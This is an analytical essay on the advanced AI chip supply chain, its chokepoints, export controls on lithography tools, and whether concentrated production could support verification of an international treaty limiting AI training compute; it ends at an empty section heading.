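# Do chokepoints in the advanced-chip supply chain support or undermine limits on AI compute?

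## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

AI chips are processors built to do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel, which is most of what training or running a modern AI model involves. Researchers and policymakers call this processing power "compute". Only a few firms can make the most advanced AI chips, the machines used to produce them, or the memory they need, and nearly all of these firms are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Several steps of production are therefore chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers control them that those suppliers, or their governments, can cut others off.

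Governments already use these chokepoints against rivals. Some researchers would like to use them to support an agreed limit on how much compute anyone may put into AI. Whether the supply chain could support such a limit depends a good deal on how it works, which is easiest to see by following one chip through it.

### Design

Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out its billions of transistors. The leading AI chip designers own no factories that could make it, so they send the finished design to another company to manufacture.

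Comparing chip designers requires a common unit, since one chip may do several times the work of another. The research institute Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' stated specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

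Nvidia, an American company, supplied 65.5% of the compute that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%. Nvidia's share is smaller when measured by the number of chips. Forecasts from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, in UDN's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, imply that Nvidia accounts for about 49% of the units shipped in 2026 and Google about 22%. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, with outside help. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's.

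### Lithography

Lithography transfers the chip's design onto silicon. A machine projects light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Other tools then etch the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the circuit in layers.

The wavelength of the light largely decides how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use the rule

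$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where R is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the "immersion" type, hold a film of water between lens and wafer. They use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so R bottoms out at about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which brings the floor down to about 10. A newer "high-NA" version reaches about 6. (Labels such as "3 nm" name a generation of manufacturing process and no longer match any particular dimension on the chip.)

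EUV light is very hard to produce and steer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, describes a machine that generates the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off nearly flawless mirrors. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and contains 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company that assembles it, reportedly makes only 15% in-house. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and the lasers come from Trumpf, also German, and Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns. Japanese firms dominate VerWey's list of suppliers of light-sensitive chemicals.

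*Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and that analysts put its share of all lithography systems at about 90%. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with it in DUV. ASML has the capacity to make only around 65 standard EUV systems and around 130 immersion DUV systems in 2026, and plans to add 30% to each for 2027, according to its second-quarter results (ASML, 2026). A single high-NA machine costs around $400 million and takes more than a year to arrive, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?*.

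Multiple patterning lets a factory without EUV print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows. For example, a layer may need lines 40 nanometres apart, when one immersion exposure cannot space them closer than about 72. The factory can print every second line, etch those, and then print the missing lines with a second mask shifted sideways by 40 nanometres. A more refined version prints a row of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and dissolves the ridges, which leaves two thin walls where each ridge stood. Doing this twice leaves four. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the next step, used multiple patterning to make its first 7 nm generation with DUV machines alone, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, relies on the same method today.

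Each extra pass takes up time on an expensive machine, adds its own rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, and has to line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres. Small errors ruin chips, so fewer chips on each wafer work. Finer features need more passes, which slows production and lowers the share of working chips further. A rival cut off from EUV machines can therefore still make advanced chips, but fewer of them and at a higher price. This is why immersion DUV machines matter nearly as much as EUV machines in the arguments over export controls.

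### Fabrication, memory and packaging

Lithography machines are used inside a fabrication plant, or fab, where the air must be cleaner than in an operating theatre because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, the relevant category for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, is lower, at 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which exposes the whole supply chain to a crisis there, though its first plant in Arizona now produces 4 nm chips and the company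 plans five more on the site.

The processor needs memory beside it that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking ordinary memory chips. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung 50% and 33% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron 18%. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

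Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired slice of silicon. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC. TSMC has some competition. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast that similar processes would make up 28% of the world's capacity of this type in 2026, and noted that the American firm Amkor and the Chinese firm SJ Semiconductor were expanding.

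AI chips take up very different shares of these three inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Phones and personal computers used much of the remaining wafer supply. Memory and packaging are therefore more useful to track for anyone hoping to count or cap AI chips, because almost all of the supply goes into them.

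### Servers and data centres

Manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers. This step is the least concentrated and requires much more common skills. DIGITIMES expects shipments of 2.37 million high-end AI servers in 2026, according to UDN's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026). It ranks Google's production with Celestica of Canada first, followed by Quanta and Foxconn of Taiwan. Dell of the United States is fourth, with nearly 300,000 servers, or about one in eight.

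Ownership of the finished servers is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad, so it understates what they can use, but Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

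### Why so few firms, and why newcomers need years

Cost is the most obvious reason so few firms make advanced chips. TSMC plans to spend $56 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and chipmakers put about a quarter of their investment into lithography, according to estimates that Sterling and Vifflin cite. Only a firm with enormous sales can recover such sums, because a smaller rival has to spread similar costs over fewer chips.

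The risk of building too much capacity also reduces the number of chipmakers. A memory plant takes years to build, but demand can change within months, so the industry alternates between shortage and glut. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three main ones now. The remaining chipmakers are wary of overbuilding. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand will last, and both TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, as the AI boom began.

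Know-how is harder to measure, but the history of EUV shows how slowly it builds up. American researchers began experimenting with the underlying physics in 1981. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an early image made with EUV in 1986, VerWey recounts, his audience hardly believed him. Intel committed $200 million in 1992. ASML shipped its first supposedly production-ready machines in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Anyone can read about much of this work in journals, conference papers and patents, yet only ASML sells EUV machines. Other companies presumably lack the knowledge, not recorded in patents, that engineers at ASML and its suppliers gained by doing the work.

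Chipmakers also have reasons to stay with their current suppliers. They plan around tools that will arrive five to seven years later, Dan Hutcheson of the consultancy TechInsights told Sterling and Vifflin, and few would risk that much money on an untested vendor.

A newcomer would have to overcome all of these obstacles, some of them in sequence. A new fab alone takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Its owner must then fill it with machines, raise the proportion of working chips to a profitable level, and win customers. A latecomer could still take less than the thirty years ASML needed, because it knows which approach worked, it can hire people who have done the job, and a state may cover its losses.

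### Export controls and compute limits

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Chip controls cover finished AI chips and immediately reduce the compute a country can buy. Tool controls cover the equipment used to make those chips, which limits what the country can produce for itself in later years.

A government can restrict chipmaking tools while allowing chip sales, or the reverse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China EUV and immersion DUV machines but broadly permit chip sales for peaceful commercial uses, so that China would keep depending on imports. The United States went further in October 2022, when it moved to block China's access to both chipmaking technology and advanced chips (Beaumier and Cartwright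 2024, *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*). Using export controls in this way, to keep chips or tools from a rival without its consent, is called denial.

A compute restraint regime, by contrast, is a set of rules, backed by verification, under which states limit how much compute anyone may use for AI training or hold without monitoring. It might include a training compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which the rules ban a training run or place it under supervision. Participating states accept limits on themselves, and each needs a way to check that the others comply.

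### Two uses of a central position

Denial and restraint use the same concentration in different ways. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) provided terms for the difference in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks of money, information and goods tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs, because scale, learning and the convenience of using what everyone else uses all favour whoever is already ahead. Firms build these hubs for profit, and states with authority over them can then use them for political ends.

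"Weaponized Interdependence" distinguishes two ways a state can use a hub in an international network. The "panopticon" effect lets the state learn what others are doing from the traffic through the hub, and the "chokepoint" effect lets it shut others out. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it, but a state may have what it needs for only one of them. The United States and its allies could both monitor and cut off users of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, the United States could compel companies to hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

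Farrell and Newman tested the idea on finance and the internet, and offered only anecdotal evidence that it held for supply chains. Chips fit it, but the hubs lie in several countries, so no government has direct authority over all of them. Beaumier and Cartwright divide the industry into four networks (design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find the United States marginal in every one except design. The country accounted for just 13% of trade in assembled chips in 2019. Its dominance in design still gives it leverage over chips made elsewhere, because it claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology. For products outside that claim, Washington needs the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese government to cooperate.

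The panopticon effect also works differently for goods. TSMC knows how many AI processors it has made and for whom, and ASML knows where it has installed its machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international registry of AI chips as one way to monitor compute, and records like these could feed it. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, and chips can later be resold or moved. To track them after the first sale, a government needs reports from data centres or a way to check a chip's location.

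Denial relies mainly on the chokepoint effect, since it strictly requires only the power to refuse a sale. A cooperative limit relies mainly on the panopticon effect, because the parties have agreed to a ceiling but lack assurance that nobody is secretly exceeding it. But a government that bans exports also has to watch for smugglers, and an agreement may also need the threat of a cut-off to deter cheats. According to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026), a recent American rule combines the two effects by extending licensing of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and by making data centres report who rents their compute.

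People disagree about whether the concentration of the supply chain helps or hinders limits on AI compute. Some argue that it makes a joint limit enforceable, because inspectors would need to watch only a few factories and a few kinds of machine. Others want the United States and its allies to keep control of the chokepoints, either to hold back a rival or to trade access for safety rules. Critics of export controls respond that a country denied access will build its own supply chain, which will end the leverage and any limit that depended on it. Still others argue that the great powers have a reason for restraint because they depend on one another's goods and each could be seriously harmed. These positions differ on how fast China can replace foreign tools, whether hardware still determines what AI can do, and whether governments now fighting over chips could reach an agreement about them.

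## The case that concentrated supply makes joint limits enforceable

A government that agrees to limit its own AI development has to worry that a rival will secretly continue. Advocates of a compute restraint regime think tracking AI chips could settle this worry. Developers need thousands of these expensive, specialised chips to train the most capable ("frontier") models, and so few factories make them that inspectors could follow each chip from the time it is made.

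Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and they believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Few governments currently share that aim, but Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development would require largely the same infrastructure as stopping it.

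### What the draft treaty would limit

The treaty begins with the United States and China because a pause by either alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by those two countries alone might last a couple of years. The two governments would form an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto, and bring in as many other states as they could. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

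The limits apply to both the amount of computation in a training run and the size of the chip cluster that performs it.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any permitted training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Holding a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

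The ban starts at a low level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want a margin because training methods get more out of the same compute each year. For runs in the monitored band, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before training started.

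The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. Sixteen of them therefore manage

$$16 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations per second}$$

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about a week and 10²⁴ takes two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitored band but would find a banned run impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident.

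Only treaty members could buy AI chips or the tools to make them. Members could normally sell each other chips after giving 14 days' notice, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues see this partly as a reason to join, because a member could own and even manufacture AI chips without fear that other states would act to stop it.

### Following a chip from the memory plant to the data centre

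These limits would achieve little if a member could obtain uncounted chips. The treaty's sixth article, on chip production, is meant to prevent this by requiring monitoring of every new AI chip from manufacture until installation at a declared site. It is also meant to keep an unmonitored supply chain from developing. The steps to be monitored include high-bandwidth memory production, processor fabrication, testing, packaging, assembly, sale, transfer and installation. Scher and colleagues leave the inspection methods to a future annex, but other proposals suggest what it might contain.

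The plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a good place to start counting AI processors. HBM has few other uses, so the number of stacks these plants ship shows roughly how many processors anyone can complete. If each processor takes six stacks and the plants ship 600,000 stacks, inspectors should find about 100,000 finished processors, and a large shortfall would need explaining.

Counting is harder inside a fab, where the same production lines also make processors for phones and personal computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with the factory's output and shipping records. Inspectors also have to know which chips are on the wafers. Scher and colleagues consider this easy for current designs, because AI chips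 have unusually large amounts of HBM and large blocks of circuitry specialised for multiplying matrices. But the HBM is added later, so inspectors at the fab could check only the circuitry, and designers who wanted to evade the rules could make their chips look less distinctive.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests two further checks. Chip designers need specialised software, sold mainly by three firms, and a "process design kit" that each fab supplies for its own production lines. These suppliers could refuse to serve anyone without authorisation. Independent laboratories could also take finished chips apart to work out their performance. The checks are meant to enforce limits on research into better chips, but they would also expose an AI chip that its maker had declared as something else.

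Testing separates working chips from faulty ones, so a dishonest manufacturer could use it to write off good chips as scrap. Under the treaty, broken chips therefore count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Packaging plants join processors to memory, so the separate counts of each have to agree there. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's H200 competes with every other leading American AI chip for at least one of three inputs: advanced wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. Inspectors at the plants that supply those inputs could therefore count the output of all the big American designers together.

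After assembly, inspectors rely on serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), written about enforcing American export rules, describes visits to data centres in which inspectors check a random sample of chips against the numbers the operator has reported. It also warns that smugglers can fake what an inspector sees, as illustrated by a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The draft treaty would let inspectors watch chips in transit, which leaves fewer moments when a shipment could change hands unobserved.

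### Is the number of factories small enough?

The argument that joint limits are enforceable rests heavily on how few sites inspectors would have to visit. Scher and colleagues believe that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20, while *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs. The estimates presumably differ because they count different sets of plants. Including memory and packaging plants would raise any of them, but the total would still be well below the 700 or more nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already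 monitors.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of former missile factories, weigh the larger vehicles that came out and sometimes x-ray them. Scher and colleagues admit that chip production would be more complicated to monitor, because a person can carry an AI chip in one hand, while a missile needs a large truck, and because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside. Inspectors would have to work inside the plants, among some of the most valuable trade secrets in industry.

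Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to spotting the construction of new fabs, but they rate inspection of working fabs "medium" for readiness, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. They give the same grade to controls on tools and materials.

Secretly building a replacement for the whole chain looks much harder than diverting chips from it. A covert fab would need advanced lithography machines, which ASML's records would help inspectors trace. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring such components could probably prevent covert chip production for years, but they worry that highly capable AI might help someone find another way to make chips.

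### Halting production

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a facility that inspectors cannot monitor properly must stop making AI chips until they can. If tracking proves impossible in general, members could ban the production of new AI chips. The council could also cap annual output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth, so that no member could build up a stockpile, leave the treaty and race ahead.

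Barnett and colleagues go further and treat a worldwide halt in chip production as a plan in its own right, the Chip Production Moratorium. A halt avoids many of the difficulties of monitoring how chips are used. Rival governments need only confirm that no new chips are being made, and satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab is running. They judge that the technology for a verifiable shutdown is ready now. They also suggest that one government might impose a halt on its own as a last resort, since fabs are expensive, large and fragile.

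Verification is easy mainly when a whole fab is closed, which would also cut off the supply of processors for phones and computers. If the fabs stayed open for other chips, inspectors would have to go inside and check what was on the wafers, which is harder. Halting HBM production or advanced packaging would disrupt other products less, because AI chips use nearly all of both.

A halt would also give up the benefits of using more chips for permitted purposes, and it would leave the existing chips where they are. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would work less well the later it began. But the fallback strengthens the case for a joint limit because, if the parties lose confidence in their counting, they can stop the flow of new chips while they repair the system. They can do this only because so few plants produce the chips.

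### Three tasks, and the one that concentration solves

Tracking new chips is only part of enforcing a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from it:

- stop monitored sites from breaking the rules ("escape");
- stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system;
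- find the existing chips that their owners have hidden.

They then ask whether each task stays manageable as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Preventing escape depends mostly on what happens inside data centres. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of declared work to check the operator's account. If doubt remains, they can cut the power to the whole site. A concentrated supply chain helps little here, except that a handful of plants could fit monitoring hardware to every new chip. That is still some way off, and Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness grade to verifying that new chips contain such hardware.

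Concentrated supply makes it feasible to prevent untracked acquisition of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten combine three measures: inspectors track each chip from fabrication to installation, governments refuse by default to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and any fab that inspectors cannot track stops production. Because inspectors follow every chip individually, tracking works in principle for violations of any size, although smuggling a few chips is easier than smuggling thousands. Control over fabs would weaken if dangerous AI came to need much less compute, because a smaller, simpler fab might then be enough and would be easier to hide. For now, Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible.

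There is reason to be somewhat less confident than they are, because they assume this set of measures is sufficient without testing it, and they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The proposals also come from a small group of people. Koopmanschap helped write the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and MIRI researchers produced the treaty, the moratorium plan and the estimate of fewer than 20 fabs. Agreement within this group is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent engineers would be. None of the proposals includes results from a trial in a working fab.

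Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling unit as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a program that detects data centres in satellite images, which found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner worked to conceal it.

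These sizes are large relative to the draft treaty's limits. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. A looser ceiling would be much easier to police. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same 1,000 chips would take about 32 years to reach. The MIRI treaty's strict limit appeals to people who fear rapid progress, but it also means that small hidden sites could undermine the treaty.

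Concentrated supply helps find hidden chips only indirectly, through sales records. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that closer work would leave about a million unaccounted for. If the tracking of new chips succeeds, finding hidden ones will be a problem mainly in the treaty's first years, because nobody could add to the secret stock and AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

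### Keeping the supply chain narrow

If enforcement depends on a narrow supply chain, advocates of restraint have a reason to keep it narrow. Barnett calls the present concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Inspectors can trace new chips more easily when they come from a few sources. If many countries acquired their own fabs, toolmakers and memory producers, a future agreement would require more inspections and the consent of more governments. Barnett rates a loss of the ability to track new production as difficult to reverse, which seems right, since a country with working machines and experienced engineers would be unlikely to give them up.

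The supply chain could also spread if someone invented a way to make AI chips without enormous fabs. Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. The more immediate concern is that existing kinds of equipment will reach more countries. Barnett therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking tools and says governments should at least refuse to let the tools spread to places unlikely to comply with a future verification regime. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart made the related argument that shared controls on tools would reduce the number of countries whose cooperation an agreement would need.

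The draft treaty applies the same idea. Members may normally trade chips, but every sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, even within one country. Scher and colleagues explain that chips add to a country's capacity for a few years, while the equipment can produce chips for many. They fear that a state might join, build an industry with imported equipment and then withdraw. Taken literally, the rule would require TSMC to get China's approval for another EUV machine in Arizona, and SMIC to get US approval for an etching tool from a Chinese supplier.

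The treaty would also restrict research into better ways to make AI chips and into more efficient chip designs. Simpler manufacturing would make untracked production easier, and a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. Together these rules would keep the industry roughly as it is. This would demand a lot of chipmakers and especially of China, which could remain dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the treaty lasted.

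Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find export controls on chipmaking equipment in only two, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. However, four of the eight cover verification methods rather than a complete agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track many items, including EUV machines, design software, masks, specialised gases and the bonding machines used in advanced packaging.

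Under a treaty, China would agree to controls on tools and get a veto over American purchases in return. Barnett wants controls before any treaty exists, when they would amount to denial because China, their main target, has not consented. Restraint advocates therefore support some of the measures that critics call self-defeating. Both camps can agree that a joint limit would be easier to enforce while the supply chain is concentrated. They disagree about whether tool controls keep it concentrated or push China to build a second supply chain.

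### What has to be true for the plan to work

The plan depends on the world's AI chips continuing to come from a small number of fabs, as they do now. Testifying to the US Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. China's separate supply chain is still small, so inspectors under an agreement made now would have relatively few Chinese plants to learn about.

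Governments also have to know who the suppliers are and what they do with each chip, because chips can be diverted even when one supplier dominates. TSMC was as dominant in 2023 and 2024 as it is today, yet Huawei obtained millions of processor dies from it in those years through a front company called Sophgo, according to the US House Select Committee on China. Sophgo looked like an acceptable customer, and nobody tracked the dies (the bare pieces of silicon before packaging) to their real destination. Monitoring of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would be designed to catch this, because inspectors would expect every die that left the fab to arrive at a known packaging plant.

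Finally, the United States and China both have to join the treaty. China's share of production is small, but the treaty's limits are low. The Institute for Progress estimates American output for 2026 at about 6.9 million chips in the class of Nvidia's B300, which is considerably more powerful than the H100. If China makes one or two per cent as many, that is 70,000 to 140,000 chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in little more than a day. If China stayed out, a single year of its domestic production would therefore give it many times the chips needed to break the treaty's limits, however carefully inspectors watched TSMC.

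Most of the plants to be inspected are in Taiwan, South Korea and other places friendly to the United States. If both powers took part, Beijing would need reliable access to those plants, and Washington would need access to fabs in China. The draft treaty gives both governments all the information that the technical body collects and lets each run its own verification. Taiwan's status would complicate any treaty with China, but Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the two powers would check on each other, which leaves a large part of the verification problem unsolved even if both were willing to sign.

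Other countries' participation matters less at first. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could detect and deter AI development elsewhere without every country joining. This is plausible for countries that must buy or rent compute from members, but it would not work for China, which already makes some of its own chips.

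## The case for allied control: denying access or trading it for safety rules

The United States and its allies already hold most of the chokepoints, so they could form such a coalition without waiting for China. Some writers want them to deny China access so that the United States stays ahead while it works out how to manage more powerful AI. Others would have them sell chips only to countries that adopt safety rules. Both plans depend on the governments that host the suppliers, and by late 2026 several of those governments were openly objecting to what Washington wanted from them.

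### Denial to buy time

The best-known control on chipmaking tools dates from July 2019, when President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China. Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the allies left a large gap in their controls. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Ball (2025) says the Dutch still let some immersion DUV machines go to Chinese firms that make older kinds of chip. China's own production of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory depends entirely on immersion DUV machines.

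In September 2026, Nicholas Brown, a former American export-control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House technology adviser, made a detailed case for closing the gap. Both work at the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new Washington think tank. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines by early 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. About 270 of these are NXT:1980i models, which the Dutch government still lets ASML sell to China case by case.

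Brown told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools to copy, partly because they cost far more than other tools and ASML spends more on research than toolmakers with many product lines. He expects China to learn to make the other tools first, and to lack enough good DUV machines of its own until some time in the 2030s. (The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts commercial-scale production around the mid-2030s.) Until then, the number of machines China has imported limits how many AI chips it can make.

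Brown and Khan then compare two futures. If imports stopped now, China would produce only about a tenth as much as the United States through 2035, even if it used every machine it has for AI chips and made no phone processors. If China kept importing about 90 machines a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it could come close to parity within ten years, provided American growth slowed and Beijing gave AI priority. Brown cares about the size of the American advantage, and does not think everything changes once China makes one chip more than the United States. He wants to preserve that advantage into the 2030s so that the United States has longer to adjust to increasingly powerful AI.

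The near-parity scenario depends on those import figures, which call for some caution. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* notes that nobody can reconstruct the CTS counts from ASML's accounts, although they are compatible with its total sales. The two years were also unusual, because Chinese firms bought heavily after the Dutch government announced its first DUV restrictions and ASML was clearing a backlog of old orders. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. That doesn't prove that China is importing fewer DUV machines, because the total includes EUV machines, which China can't buy. Still, the drop makes another decade of imports at the 2024–25 rate look more like an upper bound than a forecast.

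In *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres focus on how to write the controls. They object that existing rules depend too much on what a buyer says it will make and on whether it is on a list. A Chinese fab can truthfully say it is buying a machine to make older chips, then later decide to make advanced ones. Brown and Khan describe other ways around the rules, such as moving the machine to a restricted factory or sending half-finished wafers between plants so that each does part of the work.

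Fedasiuk and Torres propose three changes:

- regulate machines by measurable performance, such as the wavelength of their light and how precisely they line up one exposure with the next;
- presume that the answer is no for every buyer in China;
- stop ASML from servicing capable machines that are already there.

The restriction on servicing could matter most in the short run. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often do it on site. With that help, China could keep running the machines it already has indefinitely, even if it couldn't buy new ones. The American Enterprise Institute report accepts that smugglers might bring in machines as parts, that ASML would lose revenue and that China would probably retaliate. It argues that these drawbacks are less serious than letting Huawei produce near-frontier chips in quantity.

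By itself, denial limits only China's AI development. It could indirectly support a broader limit, since a larger hardware lead would presumably let an American pause last longer than the roughly six months the MIRI researchers expect. But the American government would still have to choose to slow down, and neither set of proposals includes such a slowdown.

### Rented, exported and domestically made chips

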